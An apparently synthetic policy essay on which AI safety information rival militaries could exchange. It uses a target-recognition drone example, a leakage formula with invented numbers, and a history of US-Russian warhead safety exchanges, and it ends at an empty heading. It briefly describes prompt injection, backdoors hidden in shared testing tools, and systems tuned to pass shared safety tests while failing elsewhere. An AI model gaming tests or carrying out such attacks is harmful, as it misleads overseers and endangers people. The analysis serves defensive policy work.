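# What Rival Militaries Could Share About AI Safety, from Principles to Test Data

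## What rival militaries could exchange about AI safety

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software, now mostly based on machine learning, that armed forces use to gather information, recommend actions or steer machines. The online defence magazine War on the Rocks (2026) lists uses including intelligence analysis, decision support, targeting recommendations, command and control, vehicles that manoeuvre and find targets on their own, and routine office work. Examples include a camera system that picks out armoured vehicles and a language model that summarises surveillance reports for headquarters staff. Rivals, meaning states that might one day fight each other, are acquiring these systems at the same time, and each has some reason to care whether the other's systems work properly.

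Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre give the reason with a simple case in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. If an autonomous system fires on another country's troops, that country's government has to respond without being able to tell whether the other side's leaders ordered the shot or the software malfunctioned. They also expect competition to make such accidents more likely, because a military that fears falling behind will cut its testing short, and will do so sooner if it thinks its rival is doing the same.

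A state could make itself safer by helping a rival avoid accidents. But the same help may improve the rival's weapons or reveal where the state's own weapons fail. Both risks depend heavily on what the state shares.

### Three ways the software fails

A hypothetical drone carries a camera and a program that recognises armoured vehicles. The program draws a box around anything it classifies as one, and a human operator decides whether to fire.

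Its first weakness is unfamiliar conditions. If the engineers trained the program on pictures of dry ground in summer, it may miss a tank in snow or draw its box around a tractor. CNAS calls such systems brittle because they do well in the laboratory, sometimes better than people, and then fail badly when the surroundings change. Militaries are especially exposed because they have hardly any training data for some events, above all a nuclear attack. CNAS also warned in 2021 that deep learning may be too unreliable for safety-critical work even inside its design limits. That warning was about the models of the time and may be out of date, but the shortage of data on rare events remains.

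An opponent may also try to make the program fail. He could use decoys, netting or paint against a drone, and prompt injection against a language model, which means planting instructions in text that the model will read. Prompt injection is easier for an adversary who has the training data or the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), according to *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop held by OpenAI and a Berkeley research lab. In any exchange between rivals, much of what a partner would need to check a system would therefore also be useful to an attacker.

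The third weakness is that the operator may trust the program too much. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 civilians. According to Shoker and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system first identified the airliner as a military aircraft, and the crew kept to that reading even after the system had corrected it. The commander of a second ship nearby had worked out that the aircraft was civilian, but he trusted Aegis over his own judgement and kept quiet. Software was one cause among several (the workshop proceedings also mention an aggressive commander and a tense atmosphere), but the case shows why a human veto over the drone offers no protection if the operator approves every box on the screen.

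With language models, the risk is that a staff officer will overtrust a sentence that is fluent but false. Such errors are hard to catch at wartime speed. War on the Rocks claims that in spring 2026, while American forces were operating against Iran, a false intelligence report written by AI brought Washington and Beijing close to war. It also cites research in which some language models leaned towards nuclear options in simulated crises. Simulations are weak evidence of what a real staff would do with the advice, but they are a fair reason to test models before fielding them.

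### Testing, evidence and the ways rivals talk

Test and evaluation (T&E) determines whether a military system does what it should, under which conditions, and how it fails. Testers would fly the drone over real tanks, tractors and inflatable decoys, at noon and at dusk, on grass and on snow, and count its mistakes. They would also watch the operators to see how many of those mistakes they catch. The results define an operating envelope, the range of conditions in which the system has worked acceptably.

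Assurance evidence is what testers offer as grounds for trusting a system in a stated use. For a drone, it might include a table of error rates by weather, flight logs, and a signed analysis concluding that the program is fit for daylight use over open country. The same evidence would not justify trusting the drone over a city at night.

Rival militaries could discuss AI safety through confidence-building measures. These are steps, usually voluntary, that lower the risk that a misunderstanding leads to war, such as a briefing or a notification before an exercise. The idea grew out of the Cuban Missile Crisis. Washington and Moscow agreed on a leaders' hotline in June 1963, and in 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which regulated dangerous manoeuvres between their warships and provided for regular consultation. Confidence-building measures can leave both arsenals unchanged,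 whereas arms control requires states to give up certain weapons or uses of weapons.

Confidence-building measures have a mixed record. India and China had several for their Himalayan border but still clashed there in 2020, although CNAS thinks the agreements of 1996 and 2005 probably kept the death toll down, because both sides mostly avoided firearms. A state that joins voluntarily can also leave just as easily. In 2023 Russia announced that it would stop supplying information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European transparency agreement.

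Track-one talks are held between governments, and track-two talks between unofficial experts, some of whom are former officials. Track-two meetings commit no government to anything, so they are easy to hold but limited in what they can achieve. Participants can still try out ideas that officials could not safely raise, and some participants later enter government.

### Six levels of sharing, with the drone as the example

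What a state might share falls into six levels, according to how close it is to the working weapon.

The lowest level is principles and policy. For the drone, this would be the state's directive on autonomy in weapons, plus a briefing at which officials explain that an operator must approve every shot. The United States already publishes a good deal of this material. In 2020 its Defense Department adopted principles under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A rival who reads them learns nothing about the camera or the program and cannot check whether anyone follows them.

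Development processes come next. The rival gets the procedure by which the drone's software reached the troops: a chart of the reviews, the blank checklist that engineers complete before each one (but not the completed version), the minimum standard, and the title of the officer who signs. American practice on legal reviews of new weapons is similar. The US military urges other states to conduct these reviews but, as CNAS noted in 2021, does not share its reviews of specific weapons.

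At the third level, evaluation methods, the document is a test protocol. It specifies the heights and light conditions for each flight and the number of decoys to place among the real vehicles. Under its scoring rules, mistaking a tractor for a tank is a worse error than missing a tank. The military sharing the protocol leaves out its own scores. A competent recipient could run the protocol on its own drone within weeks, and so find and repair faults it had not known about.

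The fourth level is tools, which are software rather than documents. One example is a program that adds fog, glare or blur to ordinary photographs until the recognition system fails. Another is a monitor that compares the live camera picture with the training pictures and warns the operator when the two differ too much. A military could share the source code or a working copy. This saves the recipient from having to write the tool, but the recipient may also learn what its makers were worried about. For example, forty settings for snow and none for sand could suggest that they were more concerned about snow.

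The fifth level holds two quite different things, and it helps to keep them apart.

- A failure report is an account of one event. On a January afternoon the program marked a snow-covered tractor as an armoured vehicle and the operator approved the shot; the investigators blamed low sun and a lack of winter pictures; the engineers retrained the program. An incident notice is much thinner. It tells the other side, quickly, that something has gone wrong and is not an attack, and it need not explain anything.
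- Test data are the files themselves: thousands of labelled pictures and, if the sharer goes that far, the program's answer to each. With the answers in hand, a rival could work out from which angles and under which paint the drone overlooks a tank, without ever seeing the program. The pictures alone give away less, but they do show how sharp the cameras are and whose vehicles the sharer has been photographing.

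The sixth option is hands-on access. The rival's engineers visit the test range, or use a sealed computer that runs the recognition program, and try their own pictures. No files have to leave the building. But visitors who choose the inputs can look for blind spots, and people who work side by side pick up tacit knowledge, the know-how that documents don't capture.

These six levels are an analytical arrangement, not an official scale. They are ordered by a first guess at leakage, which is any military capability, or knowledge of the sharer's weaknesses, that the recipient gains from material shared for safety. The guess will sometimes be wrong. A two-line incident notice gives away less than most testing tools, although it sits a level higher, and a careless briefing officer could do more damage than a set of artificial images. The order also does not track safety value, which is how much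 an exchange reduces the chance or harm of accidents, since even a simple notice at the right time might prevent a war.

### Where the ordering comes from

Most of the material in this section comes from two earlier inventories. CNAS discusses thirteen measures, from broad ones to ones specific to nuclear forces, and offers them as ideas to examine without advocating any. Shoker and colleagues cover foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks, and group their measures under headings from the UN's disarmament office, such as transparency and communication. This section instead sorts the measures by what the recipient ends up with.

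| Level | CNAS | Shoker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Principles and policy | Norms; code of conduct; public statements on the importance of T&E | Intended uses, as system cards give them |
| 2. Development processes | Openness about T&E processes | Procedures for acquiring and approving systems |
| 3. Evaluation methods | International T&E standards; joint civilian safety research | Baseline testing techniques; evaluation sharing |
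| 4. Tools | Joint civilian safety research, where it yields software | Software for marking and tracing AI-generated content |
| 5. Failure reports | Consultation under an "autonomous incidents agreement" | Incident sharing |
| 5. Test data | None | Dataset sharing; red-team results in system cards |
| 6. Hands-on access | None | Joint red teaming |
| Channels for talking | Track-two dialogues; military-to-military dialogues | Hotlines; table-top exercises |
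| Limits on forces | Rules of the road; markings on autonomous systems; off-limits areas; two nuclear limits | None |

A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's intended uses, its limitations and the results of red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). It appears twice because its contents can fall under more than one level. The last two rows, hotlines and limits on forces, don't fit the scale. What a hotline leaks depends on what people say over it. Limits on forces don't require sharing any information, and they are attractive because a rival can watch how a drone behaves without inspecting its code.

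The order of the lower levels is already implicit in both texts. CNAS suggests that a state describe its testing bureaucracy but withhold technical information that would help an adversary test well, which is the step from level two to level three. The workshop proceedings give similar options, from most to least revealing: states could share testing techniques, publish only their approval procedures, or just name the officials who approve worrying capabilities.

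At the higher levels, the table makes the 2023 list look somewhat more ambitious than it is. The workshop's participants used "dataset sharing" mainly to mean that AI companies would pool examples of requests a chatbot should refuse, starting with public information. They modeled joint red teaming on a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference that targeted commercial models. These proposals have the form of levels five and six, but neither comes close to giving a rival the pictures on which one's own weapon fails.

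The two texts also differ on whether states can share safety research without improving a rival's weapons, which matters more than the sorting. Shoker and colleagues treat safety and performance as separate lines of research, so states can cooperate on safety while keeping performance research to themselves. CNAS warns, for nearly every testing measure, that an adversary who tests better will field more effective weapons. Each seems right about its own example. A chatbot that learns to refuse a request for a bomb recipe does not get better at chemistry, but a drone that stops confusing tractors with tanks is a better weapon. For military systems like the drone, the CNAS warning is the better starting point.

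### How far rivals have gone by late 2026

The United States and China have announced only modest steps so far. In September 2026 they agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and on a channel for incidents. The channel could carry notices and perhaps, one day, reports. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be level three, though for advanced models in general and not for weapons. Later that month he said the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks includes this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military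 SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). The announcements include no promise of military test data or hands-on access.

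## How safety value and leakage are weighed

If Washington and Beijing exchange practices for testing advanced models, as Bessent expects, officials on both sides will have to decide item by item what to share. The six levels give them a starting order, but that order rests on a rough guess about leakage, which covers several harms that can vary independently. For example, a test protocol may help a rival build a better drone without revealing anything about the sharer's drone, while a list of known faults may reveal weaknesses in the sharer's drone without helping the rival build a better one.

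### Four kinds of leakage

The most obvious kind of leakage is an improvement in the rival's own systems. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, a brief on what unofficial US-China dialogues can safely discuss, call this proliferation. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The method makes a model easier to steer away from harm, but also more useful to whoever controls it.

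Sharing can also reveal the sharer's weaknesses. Guest and Williams treat this as part of a wider problem, in which people reveal how capable their country's AI is when their government doesn't want them to. Some may do it deliberately because they think candour builds trust. Others may do it by accident while discussing, for instance, which research their country is funding. A rival that learns of a weakness can target it. Learning of a strength, such as a drone's night vision, can also help a rival, which can invest in areas where that strength doesn't matter and may act more boldly because it faces less uncertainty.

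Cooperation can also give a rival access for espionage or sabotage. A visiting engineer can try to recruit a colleague or copy a file, whatever the topic of the meeting. Guest and Williams leave espionage out of their brief, so the topics they call lower-risk are fairly safe to discuss, but a meeting about them may still be unsafe. Sharing software creates this risk for both sides. The recipient of a testing tool has to worry that its makers built in a backdoor, a hidden way into any computer that runs it.

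Finally, the recipient's questions reveal gaps in its capabilities. If its engineers ask three times how a fog simulator handles blowing dust, the sharer can guess where their drones fly or crash. The sharer might count this leakage as a benefit, since it learns about the recipient. But a recipient that expects the leakage will ask very little, and will then probably misapply what it receives.

### Which research areas look safest

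*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares areas of research by the risks of working on them with a rival. Its 22 authors come from universities and policy institutes, with Oxford the most represented. They start by observing that researchers with foreign partners have to check identities, military links and sanctions lists, but that few of these checks cover the technology itself.

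They consider four risks. Joint work might advance the global frontier of AI capabilities, including dangerous ones. It might help the rival more than it helps the state that is ahead. It might expose secrets about some other technology. For example, two countries can't estimate how much damage an AI-enabled cyberattack would do to a power grid without discussing the grid. And it might give someone with bad intentions a chance to do harm, such as by planting a backdoor in a shared system. The first two risks both involve gains in capability, but they call for different responses. A state that fears losing its lead can still do the research alone, while one that fears the capability itself may decide that nobody should do it.

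The paper applies these risks to four areas. Its judgements, in brief, are these:

| Area | Advances the frontier | Favours the rival | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms: ways to check a claim about an AI system or its computers | Unlikely, unless checking turns up properties nobody knew about | Often avoidable, if the check covers only what all sides already know | Possible: inspectors may see hardware and security systems | A hidden flaw could let a cheat pass |
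| Protocols: written procedures and best practices | Not where they codify existing knowledge | Minimal | Avoidable, by steering clear of sensitive detail | No direct opening, though states may bend standards their own way |
| Infrastructure: shared computers and research software | Possible, since much of it has many uses | Possible, but partners can watch each other on a shared system | Possible where it builds on national systems; unlikely for general testing platforms | Considerable: backdoors, misuse of computing power |
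| Evaluations: ways to measure what a model can do and how safely | Unlikely directly, though a hard test can become a target | Serious for techniques that draw out a model's best performance | Depends on the subject: likely for cyberattack, unlikely for biased text | Small for joint test sets, larger for joint testing |

Verification can build trust without adding much to anyone's capability, because it confirms a claim rather than uncovering new facts. For example, an inspector who already has both a model and a dataset can check whether the model was trained on that data, instead of asking what data was used. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which let states fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. They also argue that if both sides build the verification device together, each is more likely to believe its results.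 The main danger is a backdoor that lets one side fake compliance, so they suggest developing the device in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

Protocols do well because agreeing on one reveals no secrets if it contains only what all the parties already know.

The ranking is based on expert judgement about civilian AI research, not on experiments or counts of leaks. The paper ranks the areas only against each other, and states that infrastructure and evaluations may still be worth pursuing. It leaves the benefits of each area to future work. This is a large omission, because what makes protocols safe to share may also limit what others can learn from them. A shared definition of an AI incident would be useful even if it contained nothing new, but it would not by itself stop a drone from mistakenly firing on a tractor.

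The high ranking of verification may not hold for weapons either, because someone has to state a claim before anyone can check it. Verification leaks little when the claim is harmless, for example that a data centre holds a certain number of chips. But the claims that matter most to a weapon's safety will often be the ones an enemy most wants to know. No military would want to tell an opponent, for instance, that its drone's training data include no winter pictures.

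### Whether to avoid technical subjects

*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security*, a January 2025 commentary from RAND, an American research institute, recommends the simpler rule of avoiding technical cooperation with Beijing, on the grounds that this would probably be safer for Washington. RAND describes three ways in which safety technology can turn into capability. Some of it is dual-use from the start, like the training on human ratings mentioned above, which can instil Communist Party ideology as easily as respect for freedom. Some can be repurposed. For example, a test of whether a model can help attack computer networks can be used to train a model to attack them. And some safety research produces insights that apply elsewhere. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. Those designs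 are no safer, but they help developers who are short of computing power, such as Chinese companies under American export controls.

RAND prefers topics like risk-management frameworks, the thresholds at which a model's behaviour should cause alarm, incident reporting, and how to run a safety institute. It says the United States could benefit from China's experience with non-technical measures, perhaps more than from its technical safety work. For example, all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, while American policymakers were still discussing the idea.

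RAND agrees with Bucknall and colleagues about protocols but not about verification, which Bucknall and colleagues rank near the top even though it is highly technical. Guest and Williams also include some technical methods among their lower-risk topics, such as anomaly detection, which identifies potentially hazardous behavior in a system. RAND's rule seems to be a proxy for a better measure, which is how much an item improves the system at its job. The proxy can be wrong in both directions. A non-technical management procedure could help a rival get weapons to its troops a year sooner, while anomaly detection, though technical, may add little to a chatbot's power, even if it would make a drone a better weapon.

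One argument against this caution is that Chinese researchers are skilled and will discover most of the same methods anyway. RAND raises this argument itself and accepts that it is partly true. It gets some support from Bucknall and colleagues, who found that China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American authors on AI safety papers since 2017. RAND answers that even a few months' lead could matter, especially if progress speeds up.

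How long the lead lasts will vary from one method to another. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) advises researchers to be careful with techniques for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities, especially techniques that took creativity, expert knowledge or lengthy experiments to find. Other methods can also be judged by how hard they were to develop. Any competent programmer can write a filter that adds fog to photographs, so withholding one would barely delay a rival. Withholding a technique that took a specialist team two years to develop could preserve the lead for much longer.

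### When safety encourages risk

RAND also worries that "seatbelts and brakes" might help Chinese organisations drive faster. This is risk compensation, or taking more risk because a safeguard makes it seem acceptable. RAND cites a nuclear precedent in which American officials withheld locking technology from Pakistan, partly because they feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons more ready to fire. With AI, a rival whose systems have become somewhat more reliable may give them more important work. That could make the rival a stronger opponent, or put improved but still unreliable software where a mistake could start a crisis. RAND concedes that non-technical advice could have the same effect.

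If better testing cuts each drone's accident rate by a third and the rival responds by flying 50% more drones, the total number of accidents stays the same (2/3 × 1.5 = 1), but the rival has a larger fleet in the air.

A theoretical argument suggests that the effect could be larger still. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance, and a disaster would hurt both. The firms can go on racing indefinitely when the shared risk is low, but not when it is high. Successful safety cooperation could in principle lower the risk enough for two rivals to keep racing, which would bring back some of the danger.

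None of this is strong evidence. The Pakistani case shows only what American officials feared, and Fudenberg and Koh wrote about firms. An army that is already fielding drones as fast as its factories can deliver them, as some may be, would have little room to offset a safeguard by deploying faster. Still, it would be odd to count the accidents a safeguard prevents while assuming that its recipient will change nothing else.

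### A simple sum

Suppose a military discovers that low winter sun makes its drone's recognition program mark trucks as tanks. Its rival flies similar drones near their common border, quite possibly with the same fault. A warning might save lives on both sides. It would also tell the rival at what hour to attack. The decision depends on a few quantities:

N = a·Δp·Y·D − e·k·T − r

N is the sharer's net gain, in any unit of harm it likes. The first product is the safety value:

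- a is the chance that the rival adopts what it receives;
- Δp is the resulting fall in the yearly probability of an accident;
- Y is the number of years for which the benefit lasts;
- D is the harm that one accident would do to the sharer.

The second product is the leakage, where e is the chance that the rival exploits the information, k is the yearly harm if it does, and T is the number of years the weakness stays open. The last term, r, is the harm from risk compensation.

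In this example, the numbers are invented. The rival has a 30% chance of acting on the warning (a = 0.3), which would lower the yearly probability of an accident by one percentage point (Δp = 0.01) for five years. An accident would do the sharer 1,000 units of harm, so the safety value is 0.3 × 0.01 × 5 × 1,000 = 15. There is also a 20% chance that the rival exploits the fault, which would do 30 units of harm a year for the two years it takes to retrain the program. The expected harm from leakage is therefore 0.2 × 30 × 2 = 12. With r at 2, N is 15 − 12 − 2 = +1.

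An N of +1 is effectively zero, since two more months of delay in the repair would cancel it. But if the sharer repairs the program before sharing, T might fall to half a year, the time that units in the field need to install the new version. Leakage would then drop from 12 to 3, and N would rise to +10.

| Case (all numbers invented) | Safety value | Leakage | Risk compensation | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
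| Share at once | 15 | 12 | 2 | +1 |
| Share after a fix (T = 0.5) | 15 | 3 | 2 | +10 |
| Share at once, adoption half as likely | 7.5 | 12 | 2 | −6.5 |
| Share after a fix, adoption half as likely | 7.5 | 3 | 2 | +2.5 |
| Share after a fix, with the wait cutting Y to 3.5 | 10.5 | 3 | 2 | +5.5 |
| Share after a fix, with extra flying that cancels the benefit | 15 | 3 | 15 | −3 |

The fifth row qualifies the second. Waiting for the repair leaves the rival's drones faulty for another year and a half. If both sides will replace these drones on a fixed date, that delay leaves less time for sharing to reduce the risk of an accident. Waiting is still the better choice in this example, but it wouldn't be if the accident were likely enough to happen during the wait.

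The sum fits a revealed weakness best, but it can also handle the other kinds of leakage. For a backdoor, T is the time until somebody finds it. When the rival gains a capability, there is nothing to repair, so T is the head start the sharer gives up, which is the time the rival would have needed to find the method alone.

If one method brings both the safety and the capability, early discovery by the rival shortens Y and T together. With the invented numbers, each year of head start gives the sharer 3 units of safety benefit and 6 units of harm from leakage. Leaving risk compensation aside, sharing a year early is a net loss of 3 units, and sharing three months early is a net loss of 0.75. So if the rival "will find it anyway", a bad exchange does less harm than it seemed to, but it is still a bad exchange. The "they will find it anyway" reply is stronger if the rival would soon find the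 military use by itself but neglect the safety use for years, as an army under pressure to field weapons might well do.

Different safeguards change different terms. Making repairs before sharing shortens *T*, and leaving out scores or exact conditions lowers *k*. Helping to install a tool would raise *a*, but the added contact between engineers would also increase the chance of espionage.

Δp may be overestimated, because a shared test can make a system look safer than it is. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* warns that widely available safety tests may lead to models that behave well on the surface and fail elsewhere. A rival could tune its drone until it passes the shared winter test, then trust it in conditions the test didn't cover.

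### What the sum leaves out

A government cannot take back what the other side has learned, and relations may be much worse in five years than on the day of the exchange. The formula uses one fixed value of e, the chance of exploitation, but the actual chance depends on how the relationship develops after the exchange. This is a reason to start with small items even when the formula gives a positive result for a large one.

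Several items can also reveal more together than each does alone. A test protocol might include flights at dawn. A procurement notice, published for other reasons, might show that the same military has bought thousands of winter photographs, and a briefing might mention that it retrained the recognition program twice in one year. Each looks harmless, but an analyst who has all three can guess that the drone has trouble with low sun on snow. Officials who calculate N separately for each item could approve every one and still end up with a net loss.

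Reciprocity is also missing. The rival may share something in return, as RAND hopes China would on incident reporting, or the exchange may build working relationships that make a more important exchange possible later. But the sharer may get nothing. The recipient will make its own assessment, including whether the offer is a trap.

The formula treats a and e as separate, but they are probably linked, because engineers who study a document closely enough to apply it are also best placed to use it against whoever wrote it.

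The hardest problem is that people disagree over every input to the formula, so two groups could accept it and still reach opposite conclusions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that the smaller the gap between the two countries, the more easily China can use AI to put the United States at risk. On that view, almost any capability China gains would count as a large harm. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, urged American officials in September 2026 to talk seriously with China about humans losing control of the most advanced models, a danger that would raise D for everyone.

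Theoretical models don't settle whether disclosing capabilities makes a technology race more dangerous. Guest and Williams report that more disclosure increases the danger in a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, but that in a later model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager it does so only where a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of winning. Guest and Williams note that both models rest on strong assumptions, such as treating each developer as a single rational actor. They regard ordinary security concerns as a firmer reason for keeping capabilities secret.

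The inputs are so uncertain that the value of N deserves little trust. The calculation is more useful for identifying which quantity an argument is about and checking whether doubling that quantity changes the answer.

### Why risk does not rise steadily from level to level

A higher level of sharing brings the recipient closer to the working weapon, but the harm depends on what the item contains and when the recipient gets it. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) shows this for a friendlier setting, the international network of government AI safety institutes. Its framework sorts items that would be useful to share by whether they contain a company's proprietary information and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security. If the answer to both is clearly no, the institutes should share the item by default. If the answer to either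 is yes, they should keep it from the network for now. Unclear cases need individual decisions.

Her risk groups do not match the six levels. Software for running evaluations, which belongs to level four, is low-risk, while detailed evaluation methods, from level three, are a grey area because they may include ways to bring out a model's dangerous abilities. Bucknall and colleagues also distinguish the platform from the methods, but Thurnherr is one of the co-authors, so this is not independent confirmation. A definition of what counts as an AI incident is low-risk, but a detailed report on a cyberattack against a leading AI company is among the most sensitive items on her list, since it would show other attackers where the company is vulnerable. She thinks the institutes could perhaps share a less detailed report.

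How sensitive a piece of information is can depend on when it is shared. Thurnherr rates the results of pre-release model tests as highly sensitive if the institutes share them before the release, and as a grey area if they wait until afterwards. She is concerned partly that companies would stop trusting the institutes, which has no close military equivalent, and partly about harm to national security. The second concern would matter far more between military rivals, so her low-risk group would probably shrink.

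The drone example shows how sharing at a higher level can leak less than sharing at a lower one. An incident notice, at level five, might read: "One of our drones crossed the line at 14:10 because of a malfunction. It is not an attack, and we are recalling it." The rival's radar has probably seen the drone already, so the notice reveals little beyond the fact that it is faulty. A manual of the development process, at level two, might list every review between a reported fault and a corrected program, with the time allowed for each and the office that signs off. Even without pictures or code, the manual could let a rival work out roughly how many months a known fault stays open in the field, which is T, and which offices its spies should target first.

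## Nuclear warhead safety exchanges as a case of graded sharing

Between 1988 and 2005, American and Russian weapons laboratories shared knowledge about the safety of nuclear warheads, which is among their governments' most closely guarded information. This exchange is the best-documented case of rivals helping each other avoid accidents with their weapons. The laboratories began with hands-on access for one narrow measurement and only later shared methods and procedures, so they did not follow the six levels in order.

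### From a joint test to open symposia

In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, Soviet and American scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. One technique, the hydrodynamic method, was to infer an explosion's size from the speed at which its shock wave crushed a cable buried near the device. The Soviet side worried that the cable would also pick up electromagnetic signals that revealed secret information. Evgeny Avrorin, a Russian warhead scientist, recalls in Hecker's *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* that at first his colleagues could hardly state this worry without revealing the secret. The two sides then agreed on a crude information barrier, a filter that removed the high-frequency part of the signal, which the measurement didn't need.

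The roundtable collects the memories of 22 Americans and Russians. Siegfried Hecker, who introduces it, directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997. All the contributors took part in the cooperation and most are proud of it, so their accounts are better evidence of what happened than of how much good the cooperation did.

When the Soviet Union broke up, the United States began paying to make the transport and storage of Soviet warheads safer. Early joint work was on containers that could survive a crash or a fire. The Americans also showed armoured blankets for warheads. A May 1992 photograph in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapons*, an archive page on the laboratories' work, shows an engineer from Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, pointing to the spot where a blanket had stopped a bullet.

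That December, on the sidelines of a meeting about another subject, Russian visitors to Los Alamos asked whether the two sides could discuss problems in dismantling warheads. Paul White of Los Alamos passed the request to Washington and got no answer. The laboratories then proposed a series of unclassified symposia, which needed no treaty, on "surety", their word for safety and security together. Speakers would cover concepts, methods and engineering, but nothing specific to weapons. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Symposia*, both sides understood from the start that the meetings were a stopgap until their governments agreed on something more formal.

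| Date | Place | Subject | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| September–October 1993 | Snezhinsk, Russia | Risk assessment; how to describe abnormal conditions | Over 170 |
| October–November 1993 | Albuquerque, New Mexico | Accident-resistant containers; safe transport | Nearly 60 Americans, 25 Russians |
| January–February 1994 | Sarov, Russia | Identifying and handling hazardous materials | 23 Americans; 60 papers |
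| 1994 | Pleasanton, California | Safety of high explosives | No figure given |

Most of this belongs to the third level, evaluation methods. Neither side would have learned how the other built its warheads from a week of papers on risk assessment. The security officers saw that scientists could talk to each other without breaking the rules, which Rodion Voznyuk, another Russian participant, counts among the main results. Formal negotiations opened in February 1994 and took only three short rounds.

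### How the 1994 agreement worked

The United States and Russia signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement (WSSX) in Moscow on 16 December 1994. It has eight articles and an annex on intellectual property.

Article 3 allows exchanges on three subjects: the safety and security of warheads during dismantlement; their protection "through external means"; and the study of what open publications already reveal about warhead design, with advice on what to publish in future. The last served the parties' common interest in keeping bomb designs from everyone else.

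Engineers could improve the protection of warheads "through external means" while knowing very little about the weapon, because a container, an armoured blanket, a guarded railway car or an alarm works without anyone altering the warhead or looking inside it. They still needed some information, and Jerry Freedman, who worked on the earlier container project for the Americans, remembers that even the size and heat output of the Russian "pits", the cores of the warheads, were sensitive.

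A steering committee approved the programme. Its members came from the American energy and defence departments and the Russian atomic energy and defence ministries, and every decision required consensus. A lower group drafted proposals, also by consensus. Any of the four bodies could therefore block a topic, which made the process slow. But it also meant that the two militaries, which would suffer most from a leak, had agreed to every topic the committee approved.

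Article 6 allows the two sides to exchange only unclassified information, but either side may mark what it sends as sensitive. The rule takes this form because officials may not give secrets to a rival, but exchanging only public information would have achieved little. Olga Vorontsova of the Sarov institute describes three kinds of information: what the two sides could never exchange, what they could exchange only with each other's specialists, and what they could publish. WSSX was mostly for the second kind. The recipient had to keep marked material from third parties unless the sender agreed, show it to no more people than the work required, and use it only for the purposes of the agreement.

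These limits relied on trust. The recipient handled the material under its own laws, and the 1994 Agreement provides for no inspectors or penalties. If a Russian engineer who read an American paper on explosives safety also designed warheads, the United States would not have known. The restrictions on readers may have lowered the chance of exploitation somewhat, but the sender protected itself mainly by choosing what to send.

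The agreement ran for five years, and extending it required a joint review and written consent. A fixed term lets a government stop without accusing the other side of wrongdoing. Either side could leave at any time on six months' notice, and the rules for sensitive material would still apply after the agreement ended.

Article 7, a minor clause that turned out to matter later, barred a recipient from suing the sender if the information caused damage. Without such a clause, an engineer who advised a foreign weapons programme on safety would take a considerable legal risk.

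### What the laboratories exchanged, and what they could not

The agreement took effect in June 1995. More than eight symposia and many smaller meetings followed in its first five years. At Sarov in 1997, specialists discussed how to respond to nuclear accidents and handle damaged weapons. Other meetings covered lightning, wildfires near nuclear sites and the danger of an insider turning against his own facility, which Vorontsova says had been unthinkable in Soviet times. The two countries added counterterrorism after September 2001, and the Center for Nonproliferation Studies counts over 36 projects on it.

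Sandia and a Moscow institute also exchanged hardware. Each had developed a sensor system that monitors a warhead in its container, and each sent its system to the other for testing. The tests showed that both systems worked and did much the same job. Russian military specialists then tried the Russian system in storage, on a lorry and on a train. The Russian defence ministry later installed some of the technology at its facilities.

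The most striking item shared was a technique for using the solvent dimethyl sulfoxide to dissolve explosive stuck to other warhead parts. Specialists from the Livermore laboratory described it in June 2000 at the only workshop on the safety of taking warheads apart. A Russian specialist immediately said that the United States "has given us a gift". The technique was especially suitable for sharing with a rival because it solved a real problem, could be explained in one talk, and would be almost useless to an enemy in a war.

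The exchanges left out the most tempting items. After a meeting between the two ministers, the Russians believed that the United States would supply fast modern computers. American rules prohibited the transfer, and Hecker's roundtable describes this as a sore point for years. Voznyuk says the authorities also turned down joint computer modelling of dismantlement and work on "transparency", meaning ways for one side to check that the other was taking warheads apart. White recalls that the governments did admit transparency as a subject when they renewed the agreement in 2000, in deliberately ambiguous wording. The laboratories then ran dozens of workshops and projects on it, but no government has ever used the results.

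The ambiguity may have helped to end the agreement. Several American participants say that after 2000 the programme took on arms control and other purposes and lost its focus on safety. White and Vorontsova remember it moving closer to sensitive matters. Politicians told the Russian side in 2003 to sign no new contracts, and the agreement expired in 2005. An attempt to restore a legal basis for new contracts then stalled over American proposals about liability and intellectual property. The participants disagree about which cause mattered most, and they also cite a general tightening of Russian security.

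### How much safer it made anyone

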